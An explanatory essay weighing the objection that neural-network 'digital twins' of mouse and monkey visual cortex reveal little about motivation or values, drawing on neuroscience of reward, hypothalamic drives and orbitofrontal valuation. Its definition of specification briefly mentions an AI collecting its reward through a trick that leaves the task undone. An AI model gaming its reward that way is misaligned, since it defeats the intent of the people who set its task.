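# The objection that models of sensory cortex reveal little about motivation or values

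## The objection and the models it is aimed at

A sensory digital twin is an artificial neural network that predicts how individual neurons in a sensory area of an animal's brain will respond to a picture, film or sound. Neuroscientists train twins on recordings from living animals, then use the twins to run experiments that would take far too long in the animals. In 2024 a group of researchers also proposed using twins for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm.

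One objection to the proposal is that a twin of the visual cortex models seeing, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Someone could know exactly how a mouse's visual cortex responds to every possible film and still not know whether the mouse is hungry, what it would risk for food or why it seeks out other mice. Human values are harder still to infer, because they include things people endorse only on reflection, such as fairness to strangers. If twins reveal nothing about motivation or values, they may have little to offer on the part of AI safety that matters most.

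### How researchers build a twin

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) models the mouse visual cortex using recordings from about 135,000 neurons in 14 animals. Each mouse had a small window in its skull above the visual cortex, and its neurons carried a protein that glows when the cell is active, so a microscope could follow thousands of cells at once. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed, facing a monitor, while a camera tracked its gaze and pupil width. It watched films meant for people, which according to *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) included action films such as *Mad Max*, because mice mainly see movement and have poor vision for detail. The mice had no task to do while they watched.

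The network that learns from these recordings has two main parts, a core and a readout. The core takes in the video and turns it into features, which one can loosely picture as things like "an edge is moving left at this spot". Its convolutional layers pick out patterns across space and short stretches of time, and its recurrent layers carry information forward from earlier frames. All the neurons share this core. The readout is specific to each neuron. It consists of a position, which marks the patch of the visual scene that the neuron responds to (its receptive field), and 512 weights, which set how much each of the core's features counts towards that neuron's activity. In outline, the predicted response of neuron $n$ at time $t$ is

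$$\hat{r}_n(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{n,k}\,\varphi_k(x_n, y_n, t)$$

where $\varphi_k(x_n, y_n, t)$ is the value of the core's $k$-th feature at the neuron's position and $w_{n,k}$ is the weight that the neuron gives to it. Training adjusts the core and the readouts together until the predictions come as close as they can to the recorded activity.

The division is useful because visual neurons have much in common. The core can capture what they share, and researchers can train it on data pooled from many animals. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fit only the remaining parts for each new mouse. They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, scaled so that 1 is the highest score possible given the noise in the data. With the shared core, they needed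 less than 30 minutes of film from a new mouse to bring the median score above 0.65, compared with more than an hour for networks trained from scratch on one mouse.

Two smaller modules give the core information about the mouse. One uses eye tracking to estimate how the screen looked given the direction of the mouse's gaze. The other takes in running speed and pupil size, which roughly indicate how alert the mouse is. Removing either module lowered accuracy by less than 3%. Running speed and pupil size give the twin only limited information about the mouse's state, since both could be much the same in a frightened mouse and a curious one.

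### What the mouse twin predicts

Older models of this kind did well on the type of stimulus in their training data and poorly on anything else. The mouse twin was trained only on natural film but also predicted responses to still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. Wang and colleagues could use it to estimate the classic properties of a visual neuron without showing the animal the classic test patterns. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for edges at a particular angle, the twin's estimate of that angle differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees.

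The readout weights also carried information about anatomy, which was less expected. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, then mapped the cells and connections in that tissue with electron microscopes. Wang and colleagues built a twin of the tissue and tried to predict each neuron's visual area and cell type from its 512 weights alone. They got the area right 68% of the time, choosing from four (chance would give 25%), and the cell type right 32% of the time, choosing from eleven (chance would give 9%). Bai reports that researchers in a companion study used the twin to work out which neurons connect with which. They found that neurons are more likely to connect with those that respond to the same thing than with those that respond to the same place.

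These impressive results all concern what a neuron responds to, where it sits and what it connects with. The mice never had to choose between two things they wanted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only parts of the mouse visual system, under passive viewing.

Other twins cover a similar range of visual areas. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes twins of areas V1 and V4 in the macaque monkey. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage of vision, and V4 is a later stage that processes more complex features such as shape and texture. The recordings were far smaller (453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4), and the researchers took the core from existing image-recognition networks instead of learning it from the neurons. Most twins cover some part of this range, which people call early and mid-level vision.

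Researchers mostly use these models to study perception. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* examines how the fineness of a pattern in one part of a neuron's receptive field affects the neuron's response. The researchers ran 10,000 image fragments per neuron through a predictive model, which nobody could do with a live mouse. Such models are usually built for the cortex, but the method also works elsewhere. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a model of the signals that the eye sends to a visual structure in the midbrain, though this is still a model of visual input.

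### Why anyone would want twins for AI safety

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the case for twins as a safety tool in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long roadmap that weighs eight ways neuroscience might help. Its fifteen authors include Andreas Tolias, the senior author of the mouse study. The roadmap sorts the proposals using a scheme from the AI company DeepMind that divides technical safety work into three kinds.

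The goal of robustness work is to make a system behave safely when its inputs are unusual or designed to mislead it. Specification means defining what the system should do, so that it follows the intent of an instruction and does not collect its reward through a trick that leaves the task undone. Assurance covers methods for checking that a system works as intended, including interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network represent and compute.

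The argument for sensory twins starts from a weakness in artificial vision. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, illustrates it with a photograph of his dog. A standard network correctly labels the dog a chihuahua, but after someone adds carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice, the network confidently labels it a microwave. People do not make this mistake, so something in biological vision must protect them. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording from sensory areas on a large scale, training twins on the recordings, and then analyzing the twins to find out how the brain forms such stable representations. Twins are artificial neural networks, so researchers can examine them far more freely than a brain. Engineers could then build the same kind of representation into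 AI systems. After running some simulations, however, Mineault and colleagues describe the direct path from neural data to robust networks as "rather narrow".

Mineault and colleagues list sensory twins only under robustness in their table of proposals. They address the question of goals in a separate proposal, listed under specification, to infer the brain's loss functions (the quantities that the brain learns to reduce or increase, including its rewards). This matters for the objection because the people who proposed twins for AI safety did not promise that twins would reveal what anyone wants.

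They do make one claim about specification, in the chapter on sensory systems. They argue that an AI that perceives the world very differently from people may misread human instructions in unfamiliar situations, and that good models of human senses are a step towards avoiding this. But this claim concerns how a system understands a goal someone gives it, and an AI could fully understand an instruction without being inclined to follow it.

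### The argument in steps

The objection is easier to assess with its parts laid out separately.

1. A twin models the mapping from stimuli to sensory responses.
2. The brain does most of the computing that fixes an animal's goals somewhere other than in its sensory areas.
3. The mapping from stimuli to sensory responses does not determine the animal's goals.
4. Goals and values are the core of alignment.

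The first conclusion, drawn from premises 1 to 3, is that twins reveal little about motivation or values. The second, which also relies on premise 4, is that twins are of little use for alignment.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Mineault and colleagues describe a sensory twin as a model that learns a function from stimuli to neural responses, possibly with extra inputs such as eye position. They distinguish it from an embodied digital twin, which would also have to account for the animal's movements and surroundings. The objection need not cover embodied twins, and it would be much weaker against them, since behaviour is the usual evidence of what an animal wants.

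Premise 2 is a claim about the brain. A theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, supports it. In his theory, mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives and rewards, and the cortex learns under their direction. Because the premise includes the word "most", it would still hold if researchers found a few reward signals in visual cortex, but not if they found that visual cortex produces a large share of motivation.

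The first conclusion needs both premise 2 and premise 3. Premise 2 is not enough alone because people often learn about one thing by studying another, as a doctor learns about the liver from a blood test. If an animal's goals left a complete and legible trace in its sensory responses, a twin would reveal them wherever the brain computed them. Premise 3 rules that out. For example, two mice might respond to the sight of a cat with the same pattern of activity in visual cortex and then behave quite differently. Premise 3 is not enough alone either, because responses that don't determine an animal's goals could still be fairly good evidence of them. Premise 2 makes this unlikely. Even together, the two premises support only the conclusion that a twin reveals little about goals, not that it reveals nothing.

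The first conclusion, about what twins teach, can be true even if the second, about what alignment needs, is false. Only premise 4 connects them, because a tool that reveals nothing about values can still be useful for some other part of the work. How strong a claim premise 4 makes depends on the meaning of "alignment". The Transmitter essay treats AI safety as the broad effort to reduce harm from AI, and alignment as the narrower task of building systems that are consistent with human values, intentions and goals. In that narrow sense, premise 4 is nearly true by definition, but the second conclusion is rather modest, since twins could do nothing for alignment and still prevent accidents. If "alignment" means all of AI safety, the second conclusion is far more damaging, but premise 4 is much harder to defend, because a self-driving car with the right goals can still kill a pedestrian if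 it misreads a road sign.

### Who has made the criticism

No one appears to have published this full argument against sensory twins. It combines criticisms that several people have made of related projects, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one critic.

Marblestone and Payne, who also co-wrote the roadmap, come closest to stating the objection. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay published by the think tank IFP, they write that existing maps of pieces of cortex are "strategically insufficient to guide AI development" because they leave out the deep-brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. These maps are connectomes, diagrams of which neurons connect with which. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five whole brains: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose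 these animals for their contrasting social instincts, hoping the differences in wiring would show how evolution builds cooperative motives. Both have a professional stake in the answer, since Payne runs the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set it up.

Their complaint seems to apply to digital twins too, since the MICrONS tissue is just such a piece of cortex and the twin that Wang and colleagues built of it also contains no hypothalamus. But while a wiring map of a fragment stops at the fragment's edge, recordings of activity can reflect signals from the rest of the brain, because those signals can change how a cortical neuron fires. A twin could in principle pick up some of that influence. Marblestone and Payne were also concerned specifically with designing reward functions for AI. Cortical maps may well be insufficient for that,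 but cortical models could still help with robustness, and the essay does not contradict the roadmap that both men had signed.

Marblestone comes closer to the objection in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory. He places the visual cortex among the parts of the brain that learn, and he expects some of the most relevant insights for alignment to come from studying the circuits that steer the learning. This supports premise 2 and gives a reason to look elsewhere first, though he does not say that work on visual cortex is useless. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. An objector who wants to move effort from sensory areas to the hypothalamus would also have to address this.

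Byrnes (2023) raises a sharper worry in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, where he hopes that the cortex will be reverse-engineered later rather than sooner. If researchers worked out how the cortex learns before they understood what gives people their social motives, they might be able to build a very capable system without knowing how to make it care about anyone. This criticism applies to research into the brain's learning algorithm, whereas the present twins model how an adult cortex responds after the learning is done.

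### Where the replies disagree with the objection

Defenders of sensory work have three replies, and it is easy to run them together. They concede different things.

One reply starts from the idea that the cortex uses much the same circuit throughout. If so, models of the visual cortex should also be informative about the cortical areas that deal with plans and choices, even if nobody has modelled those areas yet. Someone who argues this way can accept premise 2, that goals arise outside the sensory areas, but disputes the step from the premises to the first conclusion. The reply doesn't apply to the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which are not cortex. Marblestone accepts a version of the same idea but concludes that if the learning machinery is alike everywhere, the interesting differences must come from what steers it.

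The reply that robustness and interpretability are valuable in themselves does not dispute the first conclusion. Even if twins teach us nothing about values, they might help to make vision systems that are hard to fool, or give researchers practice in analyzing a network whose biological counterpart they can check. This position is the closest to the roadmap's own. Tolias also seems to hold it, at least in part, since his profile at the Simons Foundation gives one aim of his work as AI that is "inherently interpretable". The reply targets the broad reading of premise 4, on which goals and values are the core of everything that AI safety has to do. It has less force against the narrow reading, where it amounts to saying that alignment is not the only thing worth working on.

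One can also grant all four premises and the first conclusion but reject the second, as people do when they reply that sensory work is a necessary first step. The objection assumes, though no numbered premise states it, that research which does not itself reveal anything about goals cannot lead to research which does. Perhaps the recording methods and the models have to mature in the visual system, where experimenters control the input precisely, before anyone can apply them to motivation. Wang and colleagues want to extend their approach to freely moving animals and to more brain regions. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes how Tolias's group there has begun to train networks of about a billion parameters on neural activity, visual input and behaviour together. People who give this reply have to show that such models would need today's twins as a foundation and could not simply start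 from recordings in other parts of the brain.

None of the three replies is an argument against the claims that the brain's goals are set mostly outside the sensory areas and that sensory responses do not determine what those goals are. Premises 2 and 3 therefore have to be judged by the neuroscientific evidence.

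## Where the brain computes reward and motivation

Premise 2 is that most of the computation that determines an animal's goals happens outside the brain's sensory areas. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as a goal. People who argue about brains and AI often use "reward", "motivation", "value" and "goal" interchangeably, but the evidence is quite different for each.

A woman who gave up smoking a week ago is standing next to a colleague with a lit cigarette. She has a craving, which is a motivation, a state that makes her seek something now. She might pay five pounds for a cigarette now but turn down a free one when she has a cold. Choices like these show the cigarette's subjective value, meaning how much it is worth to her at a given time. Her goal, the outcome she has in mind and plans for, is to get through the month without smoking, and she can keep that goal even while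 she craves a cigarette. She has this goal because of her values, the things she cares about and endorses on reflection, such as living to see her children grow up. If she smokes, the nicotine triggers a reward signal that reinforces what she has just done, so she becomes more likely to smoke next time even though she regrets this cigarette.

Most of the evidence on premise 2 comes from rats, mice and monkeys. It is good evidence about reward signals, motivation and subjective value, and weaker evidence about goals. It doesn't bear directly on values in the full human sense, because these animals can't report whether they endorse their desires.

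### Rats that wanted what they had always avoided

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a way to change what an animal wants without changing what it sees. They taught 12 rats that when one metal lever slid out of the wall and a tone played, an implanted tube would send a pulse of salt water into their mouths. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, which rats find disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall, paired with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

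After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory rats normally get enough salt, so this state was new to them. The next day the salt lever slid out again, but no salt water followed. The rats approached the lever, sniffed it and gnawed it the first time it appeared that day, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever.

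According to the usual theory of learned desire, a cue is attractive because good things followed it in the past. The salt lever had only ever brought these rats disgust, so under this theory they would have had to taste the salt again, and enjoy it, before the lever could attract them. When the experimenters followed the lever with salt water later that day, the rats clearly seemed to like the taste, but the lever became no more attractive. A few days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in it.

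Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that combines what the animal has learned with the state it is in:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is the cue's pull on the animal at time $t$, $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned to expect from the cue, and $\kappa$ represents the current state of the brain's reward circuits. The last term adds what the animal expects to come later, with $\gamma$ discounting more distant events. In the state the rat was trained in, $\kappa$ is 1, so $\log \kappa$ is zero and the lever keeps its negative value. Salt hunger makes $\kappa$ much larger. If the learned value were −3 and $\log \kappa$ rose to 5, the lever's value would be 2, ignoring later events.

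The formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive, since a general boost would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. The rats must also have remembered that the lever signalled saltiness, as Robinson and Berridge say. The new desire therefore depended on both a sensory memory and a bodily need, and the memory without the need had produced only avoidance.

The rats' desires changed, and so did their response to the taste of salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that a need for sodium alters the response to salty tastes in many parts of the brain, including relay stations in the hindbrain that handle taste at an early stage. The rats' perception of the lever may well have stayed the same, since it looked and sounded as it had before. But Robinson and Berridge did not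 record from visual cortex, so they can't rule out that the rats' visual response to the lever changed as well.

The researchers looked for the brain areas involved by measuring Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a burst of activity, in a separate group of 21 rats. When salt-deprived rats saw the lever, Fos rose most in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain. In one part of it, Fos was 1,700% higher than in rats in a normal state. Fos also rose in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. It more than tripled in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes, but the groups were so small that this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers reported on areas that neuroscientists had already linked to reward and appetite, so the comparison doesn't include visual cortex.

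The reward signal also depends on the state of the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, activity in their midbrain dopamine neurons, which supply one of the best-studied reward signals, fell below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than sugar did.

Even in rats, motivation can change without a matching change in goals. In earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats often failed to perform an action that would get them salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the pull of a cue adjusts at once, whereas an animal choosing an action relies more on its memory of how the outcome felt last time. The general idea that a cue's pull depends on bodily need is older than their experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and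 Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that food cues attract a hungry animal far more than a full one.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

The salt experiment concerns one appetite, but Byrnes has a theory of how the whole brain divides up its work. He argues that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, begins life producing useless output and becomes useful only through experience. He calls these parts the learning subsystem. On this view, a newborn's cortex resembles an untrained artificial network, which could learn to drive a car or speak a language but can't yet do either.

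He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. Its circuits are mostly innate, like rules a programmer has written by hand. They monitor the body, run the reflexes an animal needs from birth, and have their own sensory inputs, including a visual pathway that bypasses the cortex.

A learner needs some indication of which results are good, and in Byrnes's theory the steering subsystem supplies this through reward signals and many more specialised training signals. Marblestone explains in Asterisk that evolution supplied intermediate rewards, some for obvious things like food and warmth and others for play and exploration, because survival and offspring come far too late to guide a young animal. Squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but different rewards train it, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive other people. Some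 evidence suggests that brains use many training signals at once. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre.

The learning subsystem builds a model of the world, makes plans and learns to predict how the steering subsystem will react to them. Through these predictions, an innate drive can attach to something that did not exist when the drive evolved, such as an exam result. Byrnes therefore treats an explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, as a joint product of innate drives and learned ideas. Even the theory that best supports premise 2 places the source of the drives, but not the goals, in the hypothalamus.

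The boundary between the subsystems is also less clear than their names suggest. The nucleus accumbens, where Robinson and Berridge saw the strongest response to the salt lever, is part of the striatum and so belongs to the learning subsystem. Byrnes accepts that when signals from the cortex feed into a reward calculation in the brainstem, it is somewhat arbitrary which subsystem is said to compute the reward. Marblestone, who admires the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

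### What the cell atlases add

If the cortex is a general-purpose learner, evolution could enlarge it by making more copies of the same parts. A steering subsystem full of special-purpose rules should instead need many special-purpose cells. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the mouse brain fits this pattern. They draw on atlases from 2023, for which several teams sampled cells from across the mouse brain and sorted them into types by which genes each cell was using.

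The teams found thousands of cell types in the brain, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected to find the most variety in the cortex, where one estimate had put the number of types as high as 1,000. Different parts of the cortex contain largely the same types, with modest local variations, while most of the small cell clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own types.

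Chen and Macosko express the contrast as a pair of scaling laws. If a region has $N$ neurons and $T$ types of neuron, then roughly

$$T \propto N^{\alpha}$$

In the learning subsystem, $\alpha$ is less than 1, so a region with ten times as many neurons has fewer than ten times as many types. In the steering subsystem, $\alpha$ is greater than 1, so a region with ten times as many neurons has more than ten times as many types.

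Chen and Macosko's explanation is that innate behaviours have many specific requirements that don't reduce to a general rule. To swallow, for instance, an animal has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order without letting food into its airway, and the brainstem circuit responsible has to track breathing at the same time. They think drives work similarly, each with its own cells. They cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching or nausea, and medical cases in which stimulation deep in a human brain produced despair, shame or extreme generosity.

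The atlases are good evidence of where the variety in cell types lies, but its purpose is a matter of interpretation. The retina also has dozens of distinct cell types, and nobody thinks it sets an animal's goals. Some of the variety in the brainstem must serve jobs like breathing and swallowing, which have little to do with motivation. Chen and Macosko's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It also isn't independent confirmation of Byrnes, since they thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping them during the writing. Marblestone's essay cites one of the 2023 atlas papers in support of the theory, but Chen and his colleagues wrote that paper too.

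### A hypothalamic circuit for company

Experiments that switch particular cells on and off provide better evidence than a count of cell types. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, reports such experiments on the need for company. The team took adult sister mice that lived together, kept them apart for up to five days, and then measured how much time they spent interacting in a ten-minute reunion. The longer the mice had been alone, the more they sought each other out. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. In this respect the need for company is like hunger, which the hypothalamus also helps to control, with one set of neurons that promotes eating and another that signals fullness.

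Liu and colleagues used miniature microscopes to record from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. Some neurons there, which they call isolation neurons, were active while a mouse was alone, went quiet as soon as it had company and became active again when the companion left. The more active these neurons were, the more company the mouse sought at the reunion. Other neurons, which the researchers call reunion neurons, were silent in isolation and active when the mice met.

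To find out whether the cells cause the behaviour, the team genetically modified them so that light could turn them on or off. Activating the isolation neurons in group-housed mice, which already had enough company, made them seek more. Activating the neurons before a reunion had a similar effect, which grew with the length of the stimulation. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light turned these cells on, so the activity seems unpleasant, as expected if it underlies something like loneliness. Isolated mice sought less company when the team silenced the cells.

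Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice less eager for contact, and this time they preferred the chamber with the light. But silencing them did not make the mice more sociable. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed many of the cells or that the brain has other ways to signal that the mouse has had enough company.

The circuit also shows how motivation differs from reward. The isolation neurons drive a mouse to seek company when it is alone. When it finds company, dopamine rises in the nucleus accumbens, and a drug that prolonged dopamine's action there made the mice interact for longer. The unpleasantness of being alone is also partly separable from the drive to seek company. Stimulating only the branches that run from the isolation neurons to the habenula, a region involved in negative emotions, made the mice avoid the place where it happened but did not make them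 more sociable.

The mice's drive for company can work without vision, and having sight hardly changed it. The strain that reacted most strongly to isolation goes blind from an inherited retinal disease, and a sighted version of the same strain was just as eager for company. Blind mice still have a visual cortex, so this doesn't prove that visual cortex plays no part in the drive. Sound and smell were not enough to satisfy the mice. Those that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider still behaved at the reunion as if they had been alone. Touch mattered much more. Running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth partly satisfied isolated mice and inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons the team was tracking.

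This is strong evidence for premise 2 in the case of a basic social drive. However, most tests used only about four to twelve mice, and all the mice were female. The hypothalamus also doesn't work alone, since part of the frontal cortex sends signals directly to the isolation neurons. And a mouse's desire to have its sister nearby is very different from a person's concern for whether a stranger gets a fair trial.

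### What the cortex contributes

The strongest evidence against a purely subcortical account comes from the orbitofrontal cortex. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) reports that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad discovered neurons there that place different goods on a common scale of value. They gave monkeys choices between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally happy with one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple, grape is worth three times as much to it per drop, and the experimenters can use this ratio to calculate the subjective value of any offer. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, and others tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose. Their responses didn't depend on which juice was on the left or right, so the neurons were not simply responding to a position or preparing a movement.

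A year later the same researchers found that some of these neurons respond to a good the same way whatever the alternative is. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) connects this with a basic feature of rational choice. Someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon ought to prefer lobster to salmon. Such consistency is easier to explain if the brain gives each dish a value that doesn't depend on the other options.

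The responses of these neurons also depend on need. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) had monkeys choose between bundles that each contained two different rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, their choices showed that they tired of some rewards faster than others, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed to match.

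It is less clear how much choices depend on this area. In monkeys, weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex interfered with the comparison of values but did not change the values of the offers, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. In rats, however, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) temporarily shut down the inner part of the area and saw no effect on choices, as they had found with the outer part in an earlier study (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*). The method worked, since the same rats did worse on another task known to depend on that area. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* found that shutting down the outer part did disrupt choices between juices.

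Differences in species or task may explain the conflict, or other areas may be able to take over. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that researchers have found signals of subjective value in other parts of the frontal cortex and in the striatum and thalamus. Interfering with each of these regions can alter decisions. The safest conclusion is that the brain computes subjective value in a network of cortical and subcortical areas.

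A defender of Byrnes could reply that the orbitofrontal cortex belongs to the learning subsystem and has learned what juice is worth from signals that began in the steering subsystem. This may well be right, since a monkey presumably wants juice because it is thirsty and the juice tastes sweet. But the reply is about where the monkey's drives come from, and premise 2 is about the computing that determines its goals. That computing includes working out that three drops of apple juice are as good as one of grape, and at least some of it seems to happen in the cortex.

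Animals also learn much of what they value. Robinson and Berridge's rats had no inborn interest in metal levers, and without training, salt hunger would not have drawn them to this one. Marblestone's essay describes a more striking case in songbirds. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes out closer to the remembered song or further from it. These error signals die down when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising. The learned sensory memory therefore helps determine the reward signal itself, as well as the bird's plans for obtaining rewards.

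Human values depend even more on learning. The woman who gave up smoking may be attached to her children partly because of innate drives, but that attachment gives her a reason to refuse a cigarette only if she knows what tobacco does and can imagine her life decades from now. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives of the steering subsystem. Even if they are right, an innate tendency to compassion doesn't settle how much people owe to strangers compared with their own family, and people who think hard about that question sometimes change their minds.

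### How much of premise 2 holds up

An objector could go further than premise 2 and claim that the brain computes goals entirely outside the cortex. Drives such as thirst or the need for company plausibly do originate there. But the claim conflicts with the orbitofrontal evidence on subjective value, and it goes beyond Byrnes's theory when applied to explicit goals.

Premise 2 is only that the brain computes reward and motivation mostly outside the sensory areas. The evidence favours it on the whole, but sensing and valuing are not always easy to separate. For example, a need for sodium changes the response to salt at early stages of taste processing, and a songbird's memory of a sound helps set its reward signals.

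The objection only requires that the brain do most of the computing behind an animal's goals outside early and mid-level visual cortex, since the models it targets cover early and mid-level vision. This narrower claim is much easier to defend. The body signals a shortage of salt through hormones, a mouse's need for company depends more on touch than on sight, and the neurons that compare juices are at the front of the brain, far from the visual areas. The claim also doesn't depend on Byrnes's division of the whole brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, which remains a hypothesis.

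## What a model of visual responses can determine about goals

Premise 3 is that the mapping from stimuli to sensory responses does not determine an animal's goals. If true, this would rule out inferring the goals from how the visual areas respond, which might otherwise be possible even if the brain sets them mostly outside those areas. Whether the premise is true is largely a question of logic, so a made-up example can answer much of it.

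Let $s$ be a stimulus, such as a picture, and let $r$ be a visual area's response to it, written as a list of features. The area turns one into the other:

$$r = f(s)$$

A twin is an estimate of $f$. Now suppose the animal has to choose between pictures, perhaps by walking towards one of two screens. Some later part of its brain gives each response a value $u(r)$, and the animal picks the picture with the highest value:

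$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{s}\; u(f(s))$$

The animal's preferences are in $u$, and the twin contains only $f$.

### Two animals that share a twin

Image A produces the features (1, 0) and image B produces (0, 1), which could stand for vertical and horizontal stripes. Two animals have identical visual areas but weight the features differently when they choose. An image's value to an animal is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the animal's weight for that feature.

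| | Value of image A | Value of image B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First animal, weights (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | A |
| Second animal, weights (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | B |

One twin fits both animals perfectly, yet they choose opposite images. (The weights in the table are not the twin's readout weights, which describe how each neuron responds and are the same for both animals.)

More recordings wouldn't help, because researchers don't use $u$ to train a twin. Richer features wouldn't help either. If every image in a set produces a different response, then for any ordering of the images, there is some $u$ that ranks them that way. Even a weighted sum of 512 features can rank 512 images in any order, as long as no image's feature vector is a linear combination of the others.

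If evolution shaped $f$ and $u$ together, $f$ may be a clue to what matters to an animal, but it doesn't show whether the animal wants more of it or less. An animal with many neurons tuned to small dark moving spots presumably has some reason to care about them, but those neurons would suit an animal that eats flies just as well as one that hides from distant hawks.

### Smells that mice like and dislike

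Some of the closest real cases come from smell. Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, studied a part of the mouse brain that drives inborn attraction and aversion to odours. They recorded 345 neurons in 13 mice while presenting two odours that mice like, two that they dislike and two neutral ones. A classifier could identify the odour from the neurons' combined activity. But it confused a pleasant odour with an unpleasant one about as often as it confused two pleasant ones, so the responses did not seem to group the odours by appeal.

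When the researchers used light to activate neurons at the front of the area, the mice avoided the place where they received the stimulation. Activating neurons at the back attracted them to it. The front neurons send more of their output to the medial amygdala, and the back neurons send more to the nucleus accumbens. Whether a mouse approached or avoided the place therefore depended on where the signals went next, which even a perfect model of the neurons' responses would have left out.

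A neuron's responses may not reveal where it sends its signals. The mouse twin's readout weights partly predicted each neuron's visual area and cell type, but in this smell area, front and back neurons responded to the six odours in much the same way. One weakness of the experiment is that the mice had their heads fixed during the recordings and did not reliably react to the odours as free mice do. Signs of liking might have appeared if the mice had been able to act on that liking.

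Learning can also change what a response leads to. In *Driving Opposing Behaviors with Ensembles of Piriform Neurons*, Choi, Stettler and colleagues (2011) made arbitrary groups of neurons in another smell area sensitive to light. Activating such a group with no odour present could produce opposite behaviours, depending on the animal's training. *Mechanistic Resolution Required to Mediate Operant Learned Behaviors* describes a similar experiment in which Gore and colleagues paired a neutral cue with the activation of cells in the basolateral amygdala. The cue later had opposite effects on behaviour depending on whether those cells were ones that responded to something pleasant or something unpleasant.

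Premise 3 would be false of some other brain areas. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (2025) distinguishes circuits that link particular stimuli to particular responses from circuits that sort stimuli by how good or bad they are. The second kind, which researchers have found in the basolateral amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, groups chocolate milk with the smell of a female because both are good, although they have nothing else in common. A model of the responses there could reveal a good deal about what an animal wants. The premise holds for sensory areas only to the extent that they represent features separately from value.

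### What a twin does rule out

A twin still puts a limit on preferences. If two images produce the same response, they get the same value whatever $u$ happens to be:

$$f(s_1) = f(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; u(f(s_1)) = u(f(s_2))$$

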